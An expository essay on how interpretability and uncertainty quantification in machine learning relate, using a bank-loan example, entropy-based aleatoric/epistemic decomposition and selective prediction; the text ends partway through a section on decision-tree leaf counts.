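# Interpretability and Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning: How the Two Are Related

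## What interpretability and uncertainty quantification mean

Interpretability and uncertainty quantification are areas of machine learning research that bear on how far people should rely on a model's outputs. Interpretability concerns whether people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. Uncertainty quantification expresses in numbers how uncertain a prediction is.

A machine learning model is a function that an algorithm selects by fitting it to examples. Suppose a bank uses one to screen loan applications. The examples, or training data, are records of earlier borrowers, each with features (income, existing debts, years in the current job) and an outcome (repaid or defaulted). For a new applicant, the model outputs a 0.7 probability of default, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant wants to know why, and the loan officer may want to know how uncertain that estimate is,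 since it could be based on thousands of similar borrowers or only three.

Answering one of these questions does not obviously answer the other. The bank could publish the whole formula behind the 0.7 without disclosing how many comparable borrowers the estimate was based on. It could also give a careful margin of error for an estimate from a formula that nobody can read. Researchers disagree about how separate the two questions are, and much of the disagreement is about what the two terms cover.

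### Interpretability as a constraint on the model

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) give as their first principle that an interpretable model "obeys a domain-specific set of constraints", which the designer imposes to make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. By this definition, interpretability depends on the model's form rather than on whether a particular reader can follow it. They concede that a model can satisfy the constraints and still not be interpretable enough for practical use.

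They also write the principle as a training objective. An ordinary learning algorithm searches a set of functions, the model class, for the function with the smallest average error on the training data. Rudin and colleagues add an interpretability penalty and an interpretability constraint to that search:

minimise over f in F:  (1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f),  subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

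Here F is the model class, z₁ to zₙ are the training examples, and the loss measures how badly f does on each one. The constraint is hard, meaning the algorithm may not return a function that violates it. The soft penalty allows a complicated function if the gain in accuracy is large enough, and the constant C sets how large it must be.

To see how C works, suppose the bank uses decision trees, which ask a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features and end in "leaves" that hold the predictions. Suppose also that the penalty is the number of leaves, and that a tree with 5 leaves gets 12 per cent of past borrowers wrong while a tree with 60 leaves gets 10 per cent wrong. With C at 0.001, the small tree scores 0.12 + 0.005 = 0.125 and the large one 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16, so the algorithm returns the small tree. With C at 0.0001, the scores are 0.1205 and 0.106, so it returns the large one.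 Designers can tune C by cross-validation (training repeatedly on part of the data and testing on the rest), or they can decide directly how much accuracy they would give up for a simpler model.

The penalty can measure properties other than the number of leaves. Rudin and colleagues mention sparsity (few variables or few rules), monotonicity (a higher income never raises the predicted risk), agreement with the laws of physics, and reasoning by comparison with earlier cases. They think trying to list every such property would be as futile as trying to list every accuracy measure. A property that helps in one domain can be useless in another. Sparsity usually helps with tables of meaningful variables such as the bank's, but an image classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. The choice of model form is also a constraint, because a designer who considers only short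 decision trees has restricted F before applying any penalty.

Rudin and colleagues reject the idea that interpretability always reduces accuracy, even though C trades accuracy against the penalty. They accept that extreme sparsity nearly always reduces accuracy, but they do not equate interpretability with sparsity, and they point out that people who can read a model find mistakes in the data, correct them and end up with a better model. Their case is strongest for tabular data, where most learning algorithms perform about equally well. One reason they offer is model multiplicity, the existence of many models that predict about equally well but differ inside. When there are many such models, a simple one is more likely to be among them. For images, sound and text, they grant that neural networks currently have the advantage, and they rely on specially designed networks that show people some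 of the intermediate steps. This is a weaker kind of interpretability than that of a tree whose whole calculation fits on a card. Rudin and colleagues themselves distinguish between fully and partially interpretable models, and they prefer fully interpretable ones for most tabular problems.

### Ante hoc interpretability and post hoc explanation

Building a model under such constraints is *ante hoc* interpretability, and the result is a transparent model. A well-known candidate is a very sparse decision tree that Rudin and colleagues compare with COMPAS, a proprietary system that courts across the United States use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS's formula is secret and can require more than 130 variables, so a typing error in any of them may change the outcome. The tree uses only a couple of variables and seems to be about as accurate. A defendant's lawyer can follow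 the exact steps that produced the tree's prediction, from the first question to the leaf.

*Post hoc* explanation starts from a finished model, and a separate method then produces an account of its output. A counterfactual explanation is the standard example for a loan refusal: "had your debts been 4,000 lower, the model would have approved you". Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe the basic recipe. The method takes the refused application x and searches for a hypothetical application x′ that gets a different decision from the model. Among the candidates it picks the one with the smallest value of

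λ × d(x, x′) + (1 − λ) × d_H(x, x′)

where d is the distance between the two applications, d_H is the share of features that differ, and the user sets λ between 0 and 1. A high λ favours small changes, possibly spread over many features, and a low λ favours changes to few features, possibly large ones.

The recipe only needs to feed applications to the model and collect the decisions, so in principle it works on any model. In exchange, it gives up some faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Anyone with access to the model can check the counterfactual about the debts by submitting the altered application and seeing whether the decision changes. But the counterfactual doesn't show how the model weighed debts against income to reach the 0.7. Sokol and colleagues also note that the basic recipe often recommends changes that are unrealistic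 or mean nothing to the person concerned.

Other post hoc methods replace the opaque model with a simpler approximation and explain the approximation. Errors in these explanations can be harder to spot. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS, found that race was an important variable in it, and concluded that COMPAS itself depends on race in ways that age and criminal history do not account for. Rudin and colleagues call this inference faulty, because a variable can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original model. They write that how COMPAS depends on race remains unclear, largely because its formula is secret, and they do not conclude that it ignores race.

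Sokol and colleagues observe that people without technical training, who are usually the main users, may find a transparent model as opaque as any other. Almost anyone can read a short decision tree, but a table of coefficients is readable mainly by people who know what a coefficient is. A bank can also compute counterfactuals for a transparent model, and Sokol and colleagues think counterfactuals are well suited to explaining such a model.

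### Uncertainty quantification, and where uncertainty comes from

Uncertainty quantification estimates how uncertain a model's prediction is. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) describes it broadly, as methods that output a probability distribution over the possible outcomes for a given input, or a number derived from such a distribution. Sokol and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as measuring the total uncertainty of a prediction and then splitting that total by source.

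On either description, the uncertainty figure applies to an individual case. A loan officer who knows that the bank's model is right 88 per cent of the time still knows very little about whether it is right on a particular application, which may be easy or nearly impossible to judge. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, explain that the figure is useful in practice because people may not question a model that is 95 per cent confident in a wrong answer, but have the chance to step in when it reports high uncertainty.

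Researchers usually distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. Two borrowers may have the same income, debts and job history, yet one repays and the other defaults after falling ill. With more records of the same kind, the bank can estimate more precisely how often this happens, but it still cannot predict to whom. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. If the bank has lent almost entirely to salaried employees and a self-employed beekeeper applies, many functions fit the old records equally well but give the beekeeper quite different probabilities of default. With more data or knowledge, the bank can determine which function is right.

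*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares the outcome of a coin toss with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman also break down the uncertainty of a prediction more finely by comparing three predictors: the best conceivable one given the available features, the best one in the chosen model class, and the one the algorithm returns after seeing a limited amount of data. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with the best conceivable predictor. More data shrinks the gap between the returned predictor and the best one in the class, but not the gap between the best one in the class and the best conceivable one. That second gap arises from misspecification, which means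 that no function in the class matches the process that produced the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count both gaps as epistemic uncertainty. They add that the misspecification gap is very difficult to capture, let alone quantify, and that most methods assume it doesn't exist.

### Reducible by what?

Textbooks often distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which can be reduced, from aleatoric uncertainty, which cannot. This distinction is useful but incomplete unless it specifies how the uncertainty would be reduced.

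A die roll is a standard example of pure chance, but Gruber and colleagues point out that it is also a physical process that anyone with complete measurements of the throw could predict. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the features, Var(Y|x), and everything else as epistemic. By that definition, how much of a roll's uncertainty is aleatoric depends on what is recorded about the throw, from all of it if nothing is recorded to none if everything is. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also defines aleatoric randomness as irreducible "within the chosen modelling framework". Likewise, if the bank in the loan example starts recording whether applicants have a serious illness, some of what was chance becomes predictable. But a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data, so the extra feature tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise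 epistemic uncertainty.

The model class matters as much as the features do. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) compared models' uncertainty with the true uncertainty in a two-class problem whose probabilities they knew. The true boundary between the classes was a curve. A logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, stayed more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, however many examples it was trained on. When they trained neural networks on 20,000 examples, those with one or two hidden units showed the same excess uncertainty, but wider ones did not. An analyst who had only tried adding data would have wrongly attributed the excess to noise in the problem itself rather than to the limits of the model. Transparent models can have the same problem because their designers restrict the model class on purpose, but only if the restriction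 excludes the true relationship.

Whether more data reduces a model's ignorance also depends on where the data comes from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that in some cases no amount of data from the usual source reduces that ignorance, but a single observation from another source removes it. A bank that lends only to employees is nearly in this position with beekeepers, because more loans to employees would teach its model little about them.

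Researchers disagree about how much trouble this makes for the two terms. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought whose definitions conflict, and Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two terms are too few for all the quantities researchers have in mind. But Sale and others (2026, cited by Alamri and colleagues) defend the distinction as sound so long as people state the modelling setup it belongs to. It seems most useful to read "aleatoric" and "epistemic" this way, as relative to a set of features, a model class and a source of data. Whether some uncertainty is irreducible then depends on which of these are held fixed.

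### One probability or a spread of probabilities

The bank's 0.7 is a first-order prediction, meaning that the model outputs one probability distribution over the outcomes for each applicant. A second-order prediction is a distribution over such distributions. It might put most of its weight on default probabilities between 0.68 and 0.72, or spread it from 0.2 to 0.95, and the mean could be 0.7 in both cases.

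A single probability leaves out how much is known, as two coins show. The first has landed heads in almost exactly half of a million tosses, so its owner can be practically certain that it is fair. The second comes from a maker of trick coins, and its chance of heads, α, could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal plausibility. The probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 for both coins. For the trick coin, this is the average over all possible values of α, found by integrating α from 0 to 1. Each possible bias towards heads is cancelled by an equally plausible bias towards tails, so the result does not show that α is unknown. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who observed that not knowing the chances of two events and knowing them to be equal are "two quite different states of knowledge".

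Someone who can wait, decline the bet or run a test first should treat the two coins differently, because twenty trial tosses would reveal a lot about the trick coin and almost nothing about the fair one. Lenders are nearly always in this position, since they can ask for another document or pass the file to a human colleague. Defenders of purely probabilistic methods sometimes argue that a single number is enough, because the difference between the coins is irrelevant to a bet on the next toss alone, but this argument works only for someone who has to bet immediately.

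A standard neural network classifier outputs one probability distribution per input, as do most simple transparent models. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore describe such a network as capturing aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, a related paper from 2021, states that an agent that commits to one precise distribution has zero epistemic uncertainty. The value is zero because a single distribution cannot represent epistemic uncertainty, and the actual uncertainty about the right prediction may be very large.

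### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

A second-order prediction requires more than one candidate function. The Bayesian method gives every function in the model class a weight before training, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, increasing the weight of functions that made the observed data more probable. The updated weights, called the posterior distribution, show how far the data narrow the choice of function. As Gillis and Trappenberg explain, nobody can compute the posterior exactly for any but the simplest neural networks. Much of the field therefore consists of approximations. A common but rather crude one is an ensemble, in which an engineer trains several models separately, for instance from different random starting points, and treats their predictions for an applicant as a small sample of the predictions that remain plausible given the data.

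The usual way of turning such a sample into numbers relies on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For an event with probability p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

in units of bits. The entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, since there is nothing left to learn, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5.

Alamri and colleagues credit the decomposition of entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts to work that Gal published in 2016. Depeweg and colleagues used it for Bayesian neural networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017). For an ensemble, the total uncertainty is the entropy of the average of the members' predicted probabilities. The aleatoric part is the average of the entropies of the members' individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part.

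total = average member entropy + remainder

The labels make sense because choosing a single member removes any doubt about which function to use, so any unpredictability still present is due to chance under that member. The remainder appears only when the members differ. It is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, or how much one would learn about which model is right by seeing what the applicant does. It can never be negative, because the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies.

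If two members predict default probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the applicant, their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is H(0.5) = 1 bit. The first prediction has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. The second has the same entropy because H(p) = H(1 − p). The aleatoric part is therefore 0.469 bits, and the epistemic part is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If both members instead predict 0.5, the total is still 1 bit, but each prediction's entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part is 0.

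The same arithmetic separates the two coins, with the average now running over all the values that α might have.

| Case | Average probability | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Two members, both 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two members, both 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
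| Trick coin, no tosses yet | 0.5 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Trick coin after 10 heads in 20 tosses | 0.5 | 1 | 0.968 | 0.032 |

Between the last two rows, the owner of the trick coin learns a lot from twenty tosses, but the total stays the same. A system that reported only the total, or only the averaged probability, would show no change.

The split suggests that the bank should treat two predictions of 50 per cent differently, depending on whether the members agree. If they disagree, more records of similar borrowers should help, and it may be sensible to delay the decision. If they all predict 0.5, more of the same records would not help, and the bank can price the risk or look for a new feature. Some experiments support acting on this difference. Gruber and colleagues cite work on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people should label next. In that work, choosing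 examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved the model more than choosing at random or by entropy.

An epistemic part of zero, however, means only that the members agree, and models that share a mistaken assumption can agree on a wrong answer. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, and other researchers doubt that the two terms measure what they are named for. The split also does not show whether the model is calibrated, that is, whether defaults occur in about 70 per cent of the cases to which it gives 0.7.

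How much the members can disagree also depends on their model class. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a new point far from the training examples. If the class contains only straight boundaries, every boundary that fits the examples puts the point on the same side, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the class also allows curved boundaries, some that fit the same examples put the point on one side and some on the other. The model class is F in Rudin and colleagues' training objective, and the designer of a transparent model narrows it so that people can follow the result.

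## Four claims about how the two are related

The choice of model class therefore links interpretability to uncertainty in at least one way. Researchers have drawn very different conclusions from such links, and most of these conclusions are versions of one of four claims. The table orders the claims by how closely they connect interpretability and uncertainty.

| Claim | What would make it true | What would refute it |
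|---|---|---|
| The two meet different needs | A person can have a full answer to "how did the model get this?" and still not know how uncertain it is, or the reverse | A full answer to either question always contains an answer to the other |
| They complement each other | People who have both catch mistakes that they would miss with only one | Adding one to the other never helps, or makes people's judgements worse |
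| Uncertainty is one form of transparency | Uncertainty estimates give people true information about a model, of a kind that "transparency" covers | The estimates are false, or "transparency" covers only how a model reaches its outputs |
| They are one idea (the one-idea claim) | Some single idea, which one can state without mentioning either property, settles what both amount to | That idea stays fixed in some case while one property changes and the other does not |

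Someone can consistently hold that interpretability and uncertainty quantification meet different needs, that they complement each other, and that uncertainty is a form of transparency. The remaining claim, that the two are one idea, is harder to combine with these, although two views of one idea could still be useful to different people.

### Identity, necessity, support and purpose

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from sliding between four relations, which the bank's loans can illustrate.

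*Identity* means two descriptions pick out one thing. A 0.7 probability of default and a 0.3 probability of repayment are one estimate stated in two ways. *Necessity* means one thing cannot exist without another. The bank cannot estimate default rates without records of past loans, though the records could exist without the estimate. *Mutual support* means each makes the other better or more useful, as a payslip and a bank statement make each other more credible. *Common purpose* means only that both serve the same aim. Collateral and credit checks both protect the bank against losses, and a bank with enough collateral may skip the check.

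If two things are identical, neither can exist without the other, but the converse does not hold. Even if one thing is necessary for another, supports it and shares its purpose, that does not prove the two are identical.

### What a system knows and what it does not

Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, argue that people who make decisions with the help of AI need both explanations and uncertainty estimates. Explanations help them understand what the AI "knows", and uncertainty estimates what it does not "know". The setting is a military coalition that several countries have formed at short notice. An analyst may have to use a partner's unfamiliar software on data unlike the data it learned from, with no time to find out by experience where it goes wrong. The analyst therefore has to decide case by case how far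 to trust it, which Tomsett and colleagues call rapid trust calibration. (Calibration here concerns a person's trust, not the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.)

Their reason for wanting explanations comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who argued in 2017 that people need interpretability when their objectives differ from the model's. For example, a vision model may have learned to identify types of vehicle, while the analyst wants to know how much of a threat the vehicles pose. Uncertainty estimates matter because much of what the cameras record will be unlike anything in the training data.

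In their example scenario, a neural network identifies enemy vehicles in camera images. The network classifies a vehicle, and an explanation shows the analyst that the network focused on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy uses several patterns on all types of vehicle, and so concludes that the classification may be wrong. Later the network classifies another vehicle, but with high epistemic uncertainty. The enemy has introduced a new camouflage pattern that was not in the training data, and the analyst does not know about it. Because the uncertainty is high, the analyst knows not to rely on the classification. An explanation alone could have misled the analyst here, because the network's internal representation of such an unfamiliar image may not mean anything.

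If the scenario is realistic, it supports both the claim about different needs and the claim about complementarity. Uncertainty estimates could easily have missed the network's reliance on camouflage. If every member of an ensemble had learned the same shortcut, their predictions would agree and the epistemic uncertainty would be low. The explanation exposed the mistake only because the analyst knew something about the enemy that the network had not learned.

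The first half of the scenario has real counterparts, though Tomsett and colleagues call the scenario "somewhat contrived". *Explainability and uncertainty* (Salvi, Seoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant when there was a ruler in the photograph, because the training set had more rulers in its pictures of malignant lesions. It also describes a pneumonia model that performed well on data from its own hospitals and worse elsewhere, partly because it had learned to detect portable X-ray machines, which staff often use for severely ill patients.

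This scenario, however, only involves explanations of a neural network. With a transparent model, the analyst might see from the rules that none covers the new pattern. The scenario is therefore better evidence about post hoc explanation than about ante hoc interpretability, and the same is true of most writing in favour of complementarity.

### Evidence that the two work better together

The claim that interpretability and uncertainty quantification complement each other needs its own evidence, because two fields can differ without being useful to each other. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) proposes using the uncertainty of each case to guide its explanation. The paper's motivation is that uncertainty estimates vary from case to case but may be hard for end users to interpret, while explanations are easier to understand but most methods produce the same type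 for every case. Under this approach, a bank might withhold a counterfactual from the self-employed beekeeper and explain instead that the case resembles almost none of the bank's records.

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides some evidence that this could work. It reports that, for models of tabular data, epistemic uncertainty correlates strongly with the stability and faithfulness of explanations. If the correlations hold widely, a bank could use the uncertainty figure as a warning about the explanation as well as about the prediction.

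That is support in one direction, from uncertainty to explanation. It does little to settle whether the two are one idea, because a common cause could also produce such correlations. Where training examples are scarce, for example, small changes in training can alter both a model's predictions and the explanations of them.

### Uncertainty as a form of transparency

In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021) use "transparency" to mean any effort to give the people concerned relevant information about how a model works, so that they can understand, improve or contest its predictions. This is broader than the sense in which a short decision tree is transparent. They complain that machine learning researchers have mostly treated explainability as if it were all there is to transparency. A person may know why a model behaved as it did and still be unable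 to tell whether it is wrong, or whether it has learned enough for the task.

Their running example is a tool that estimates a patient's probability of having breast cancer. The disease is more common among older people, so the training data may include few young patients, and the tool may make more mistakes with them. High epistemic uncertainty for young patients would alert the developers to this gap in the data, and they could collect more. An explanation of one young patient's result might well not reveal the gap.

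The example also shows how uncertainty can help to explain a decision. Suppose that telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy is 100 times as bad as the opposite mistake. If the probability of cancer is p, reporting "healthy" has an expected loss of 100p and reporting "cancer" has an expected loss of 1 − p. The second is lower whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The tool therefore flags a patient at 3 per cent because the expected loss is 3 for "healthy" and 0.97 for "cancer". Bhatt and colleagues point out that uncertainty can help people see, after the fact, why an automated system made a particular decision. But the calculation explains only the step from the probability to the decision, not how the model got from the patient's test results to 3 per cent, which is what interpretability is about.

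Bhatt and colleagues also make a claim of necessity, that a transparent model requires well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, because badly calibrated ones give people false information. Sokol and colleagues make the claim in the opposite direction, that interpretability is necessary for a strong notion of uncertainty quantification. The reason Bhatt and colleagues give supports a narrower claim, which they also make, that uncertainty estimates must be calibrated before anyone can use them as a form of transparency. A decision tree that outputs "approve" or "refuse" without probabilities gives no false information about its uncertainty, and a loan officer can still follow every step of it.

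Bhatt and colleagues' central claim is easy to accept on their definition, because a calibrated estimate is true and relevant information about a model. For the same reason, the claim implies little about interpretability as a constraint on a model's form. They call uncertainty a "complementary" form of transparency in one place and an "alternative" form in another. Their argument fits "complementary" better, since neither the example of the young patients nor the example of the patient flagged at 3 per cent is a reason to do without explanations.

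Other researchers treat uncertainty as part of explainability. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires an explainable system to give reasons, to put them in a form its audience understands, and to ensure that they correctly reflect how it works. The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. A bird classifier given a picture of an apple might reply that it could find no bird and so cannot answer. Phillips and colleagues call this "both an answer and an explanation". Given a picture of a blurred bird, the classifier might reply that there is a bird but that the image quality is too low to identify it.

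Both replies explain something, but only because each includes a reason. A confidence of 0.3 alone would justify the same refusal, but the user wouldn't know whether the problem was the apple or the blur. This is a difficulty for *Explainability through uncertainty* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024), which takes the still bolder position that uncertainty is itself an explainable-AI technique. The paper describes uncertainty estimates as indicating when people should and should not trust a model's output. That is useful to know, but it doesn't explain why the model produced the output.

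### Two sides of the same coin

Some writers use language that suggests the two fields are the same. Seuss (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification to Enhance Trustability*, writes that they "in a sense" show "two sides of the same coin". But Seuss then discusses combining them as distinct things, since explanation methods try to show how a decision was reached and uncertainty quantification tries to assess realistically how reliable it is. Seuss hopes that together they will be more than the sum of their parts, which treats them as complementary.

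Seuss's own example supports this. A system that recognises emotions reports that a person is 30 per cent likely to be sad, because something covers the mouth. It could add that with the mouth uncovered, it would have put the probability of "happy" at 80 per cent. The first report would still make sense with either the percentage or the reason removed. The bank's 0.7 and 0.3 can't be separated in this way, because each number determines the other.

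Seuss sees trust as the shared purpose of the two fields. Seuss suggests renaming the "Interpretability" pillar of Responsible AI, a framework of desirable properties for AI systems, as "Trust", and treating explainable AI as only one method of achieving it. Abeyrathna and Hafver (2025), in *Increasing Confidence in AI Models by Explaining Uncertainty in Predictions*, start from the problem of models that are confidently wrong, which both fields address. They present interpretable models and explanations as one way to address it and uncertainty quantification as another, but warn that explanations can be convincing yet incorrect.

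If interpretability and uncertainty quantification share an aim, it is that people should rely on a model only when that reliance is justified. Rudin and colleagues insist that interpretable models do not necessarily create trust and may lead to distrust, because they let people decide whether to trust a model. Bhatt and colleagues likewise want uncertainty estimates to produce appropriate trust rather than more trust.

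Salvi and colleagues use the coin metaphor in their title and again in their closing line, where it describes the "complementary nature" of interpretability and uncertainty quantification. They propose combining the two in medical AI, partly by measuring how much an explanation varies when the input or the model changes slightly. They warn that a model may consistently rely on the same region of a scan and still misread it every time, so low uncertainty about the region does not guarantee a correct prediction. Their warning implies that explanation and reliability are different things.

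### One underlying idea

Sokol and colleagues propose that ante hoc interpretability and uncertainty quantification are not only complementary but "different views of the same underlying idea", because both depend on explicit assumptions about the model's form. They add that interpretability is necessary for a strong notion of uncertainty quantification, and that uncertainty quantification enhances interpretability. These claims of identity, necessity and support each need their own evidence. A reliable uncertainty estimate from an uninterpretable model would count against necessity, unless "strong" already means "resting on an interpretable model", in which case no evidence could count against it. Proof that uncertainty estimates improve transparent models would establish the claim of support but not the claim of identity.

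Sokol and colleagues also accept that in many low-stakes settings a transparent model that outputs only a decision may be enough, which would make uncertainty quantification redundant. If people can have interpretability and do without uncertainty quantification, the two cannot be identical in the way the bank's two probabilities are. The claim that they are one idea has to mean something looser, perhaps that both properties come from one way of building models.

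They credit Rudin and colleagues with having briefly noted the link. None of the ten challenges that Rudin and colleagues set out for interpretable machine learning is about quantifying uncertainty. The subject is one item in a closing list of problems that did not make the top ten, under the question "Can we convey uncertainty clearly?" In two sentences, they write that uncertainty quantification is always important and refer the reader to Tomsett and colleagues on the importance of having both interpretability and uncertainty quantification, and to work by Antorán and others on interpretable uncertainty estimates. Nothing in this suggests that the two are one idea.

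Another item in the same list may be more useful to Sokol and colleagues. Rudin and colleagues remark that one could count most of applied Bayesian statistics as interpretable machine learning. Bayesian models normally come with a posterior distribution, so this would be a large family of models that are interpretable and also quantify uncertainty. However, Rudin and colleagues do not mention the posterior. They call these models interpretable because statisticians build them from an understandable account of how the data arose.

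## Whether a transparent model's signs of unreliability count as uncertainty quantification

A Bayesian model's posterior distribution is an explicit measure of uncertainty. Most transparent models have no such measure, but people who read one often find signs that a particular prediction may be unreliable, such as a rule based on three past borrowers. If such signs count as uncertainty quantification, and every transparent model has them, then a bank that builds a transparent model also gets uncertainty quantification, and the one-idea claim looks more plausible. Otherwise the bank has to build the uncertainty quantification separately.

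### Four tests for a sign of unreliability

Four tests help to decide whether a sign counts.

To count as uncertainty quantification, a sign of unreliability has to vary between inputs. A model's overall accuracy of 88 per cent does not qualify because it is the same for every applicant.

To count as uncertainty quantification, a sign of unreliability must bear on the chance of an error or its likely size. The number of splits on the path through a decision tree varies between applicants, but a longer path doesn't necessarily lead to a worse prediction.

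To count as uncertainty quantification, a sign of unreliability has to be produced by the model. A loan officer who notices that a set of rules never mentions self-employment may be right to doubt its prediction for a self-employed beekeeper, but that doubt comes from the officer's own knowledge of beekeepers.

The sign must be checkable, meaning that someone can compare it with what happened afterwards. If the bank marks a tenth of its predictions as doubtful, it can later see whether those were wrong more often than the rest. Nobody can check a general warning to take care with unusual applicants until someone decides which applicants are unusual.

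### A calibrated number or a refusal to answer

Under a strict definition of "uncertainty quantification", a transparent model's sign of unreliability must be a calibrated number. Under a looser definition, it is enough for the sign to rank predictions by reliability, or for the model to abstain (give no answer) when its prediction would be unreliable.

Suppose a model gives three applicants confidences of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and these match the observed frequencies. If a programmer replaces each figure with its square root, they become 0.77, 0.89 and 0.95. The ranking stays the same, so the bank can move the threshold and have the model abstain on the same applicants as before. But every figure is now too high, so the model still quantifies uncertainty on the loose reading but no longer does on the strict one.

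The loose reading has a formal version called selective prediction. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) defines it using a function g that assigns a score to each input x. The system returns the classifier's prediction f(x) if the score is at most a threshold τ, and a rejection symbol ⊥ otherwise. The score can come from the highest class probability or from entropy, but it doesn't have to be a probability.

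Chow's rule combines the two readings. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes it as the optimal way to abstain when errors and abstentions have known costs. The classifier predicts the most probable class only if its probability is high enough. Suppose a wrong decision costs the bank 10,000 on average, and passing the application to a human colleague costs 500. If the most probable outcome has probability p, answering costs 10,000 × (1 − p) on average, so the model should abstain whenever p is below 0.95. This works only if p is calibrated. With the square-rooted figures, an applicant whose true p is 0.92 gets 0.96, so the model answers at an expected cost of 800, when abstaining would cost 500. A ranking is enough to decide which applications a colleague should look at first, but not how many to pass on.

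A model can also abstain for different reasons. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Roughly, an input is ambiguous if it lies where the classes overlap, and novel if it is unlike the training data. *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) notes that abstaining is particularly useful in both cases, but that researchers have studied them extensively in separate literatures. A sign of unreliability can identify one kind of input well and be useless or misleading for the other, as several of the following models show.

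| Model | Sign | Variation | Relevance | Origin | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list with a verdict only | The reader's own doubts | Yes | If the reader is right | No | If the reader records them |
| Decision-tree leaf | Training counts | Yes, between leaves | Yes, for cases like the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic regression | Probability | Yes | Only near the training data | Yes | Yes |
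| Linear regression | Prediction variance | Yes | If the relationship is a straight line | Yes | Yes |
| Abstaining prototype model | Low scores for every class | Yes | For unfamiliar inputs | Yes, apart from the threshold | Yes |

### A rule list that gives only a verdict

Suppose the bank uses three rules. If an applicant's debts exceed half of their yearly income, the bank turns the application down. Otherwise, if they have missed a payment in the past year, the bank turns it down. Otherwise, the bank approves it. Anyone can follow these rules, and their only output is approval or rejection.

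A reader can still find reasons to doubt some of the list's decisions, but these reasons don't show that an error is likely. An applicant whose debts are 49.9 per cent of income is only just under the debt rule's limit. The final rule approves everyone who matched no earlier rule, including people unlike any past borrower. If borrowers with debts of 45 and 55 per cent of income default equally often, being close to the limit doesn't matter, but the reader can't check this because the list doesn't include default rates.

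The list also does not show how much evidence is behind it. Two banks might derive the same three rules, one from 500 past loans and the other from 500,000, and a reader could not tell from the lists which bank had more data. So the rule list does not quantify uncertainty on either reading, although it is about as transparent as a model can be. It would do so if each bank printed next to every rule how many past borrowers the rule covered and how many of those it got wrong.

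### A decision-tree leaf with its training counts

A decision tree can supply such counts easily, because the training algorithm sorts past borrowers into the leaves anyway. According to Sokol and colleagues, a tree's uncertainty estimates depend on how it divides the feature space into boxes and on the number and classes of its training examples.

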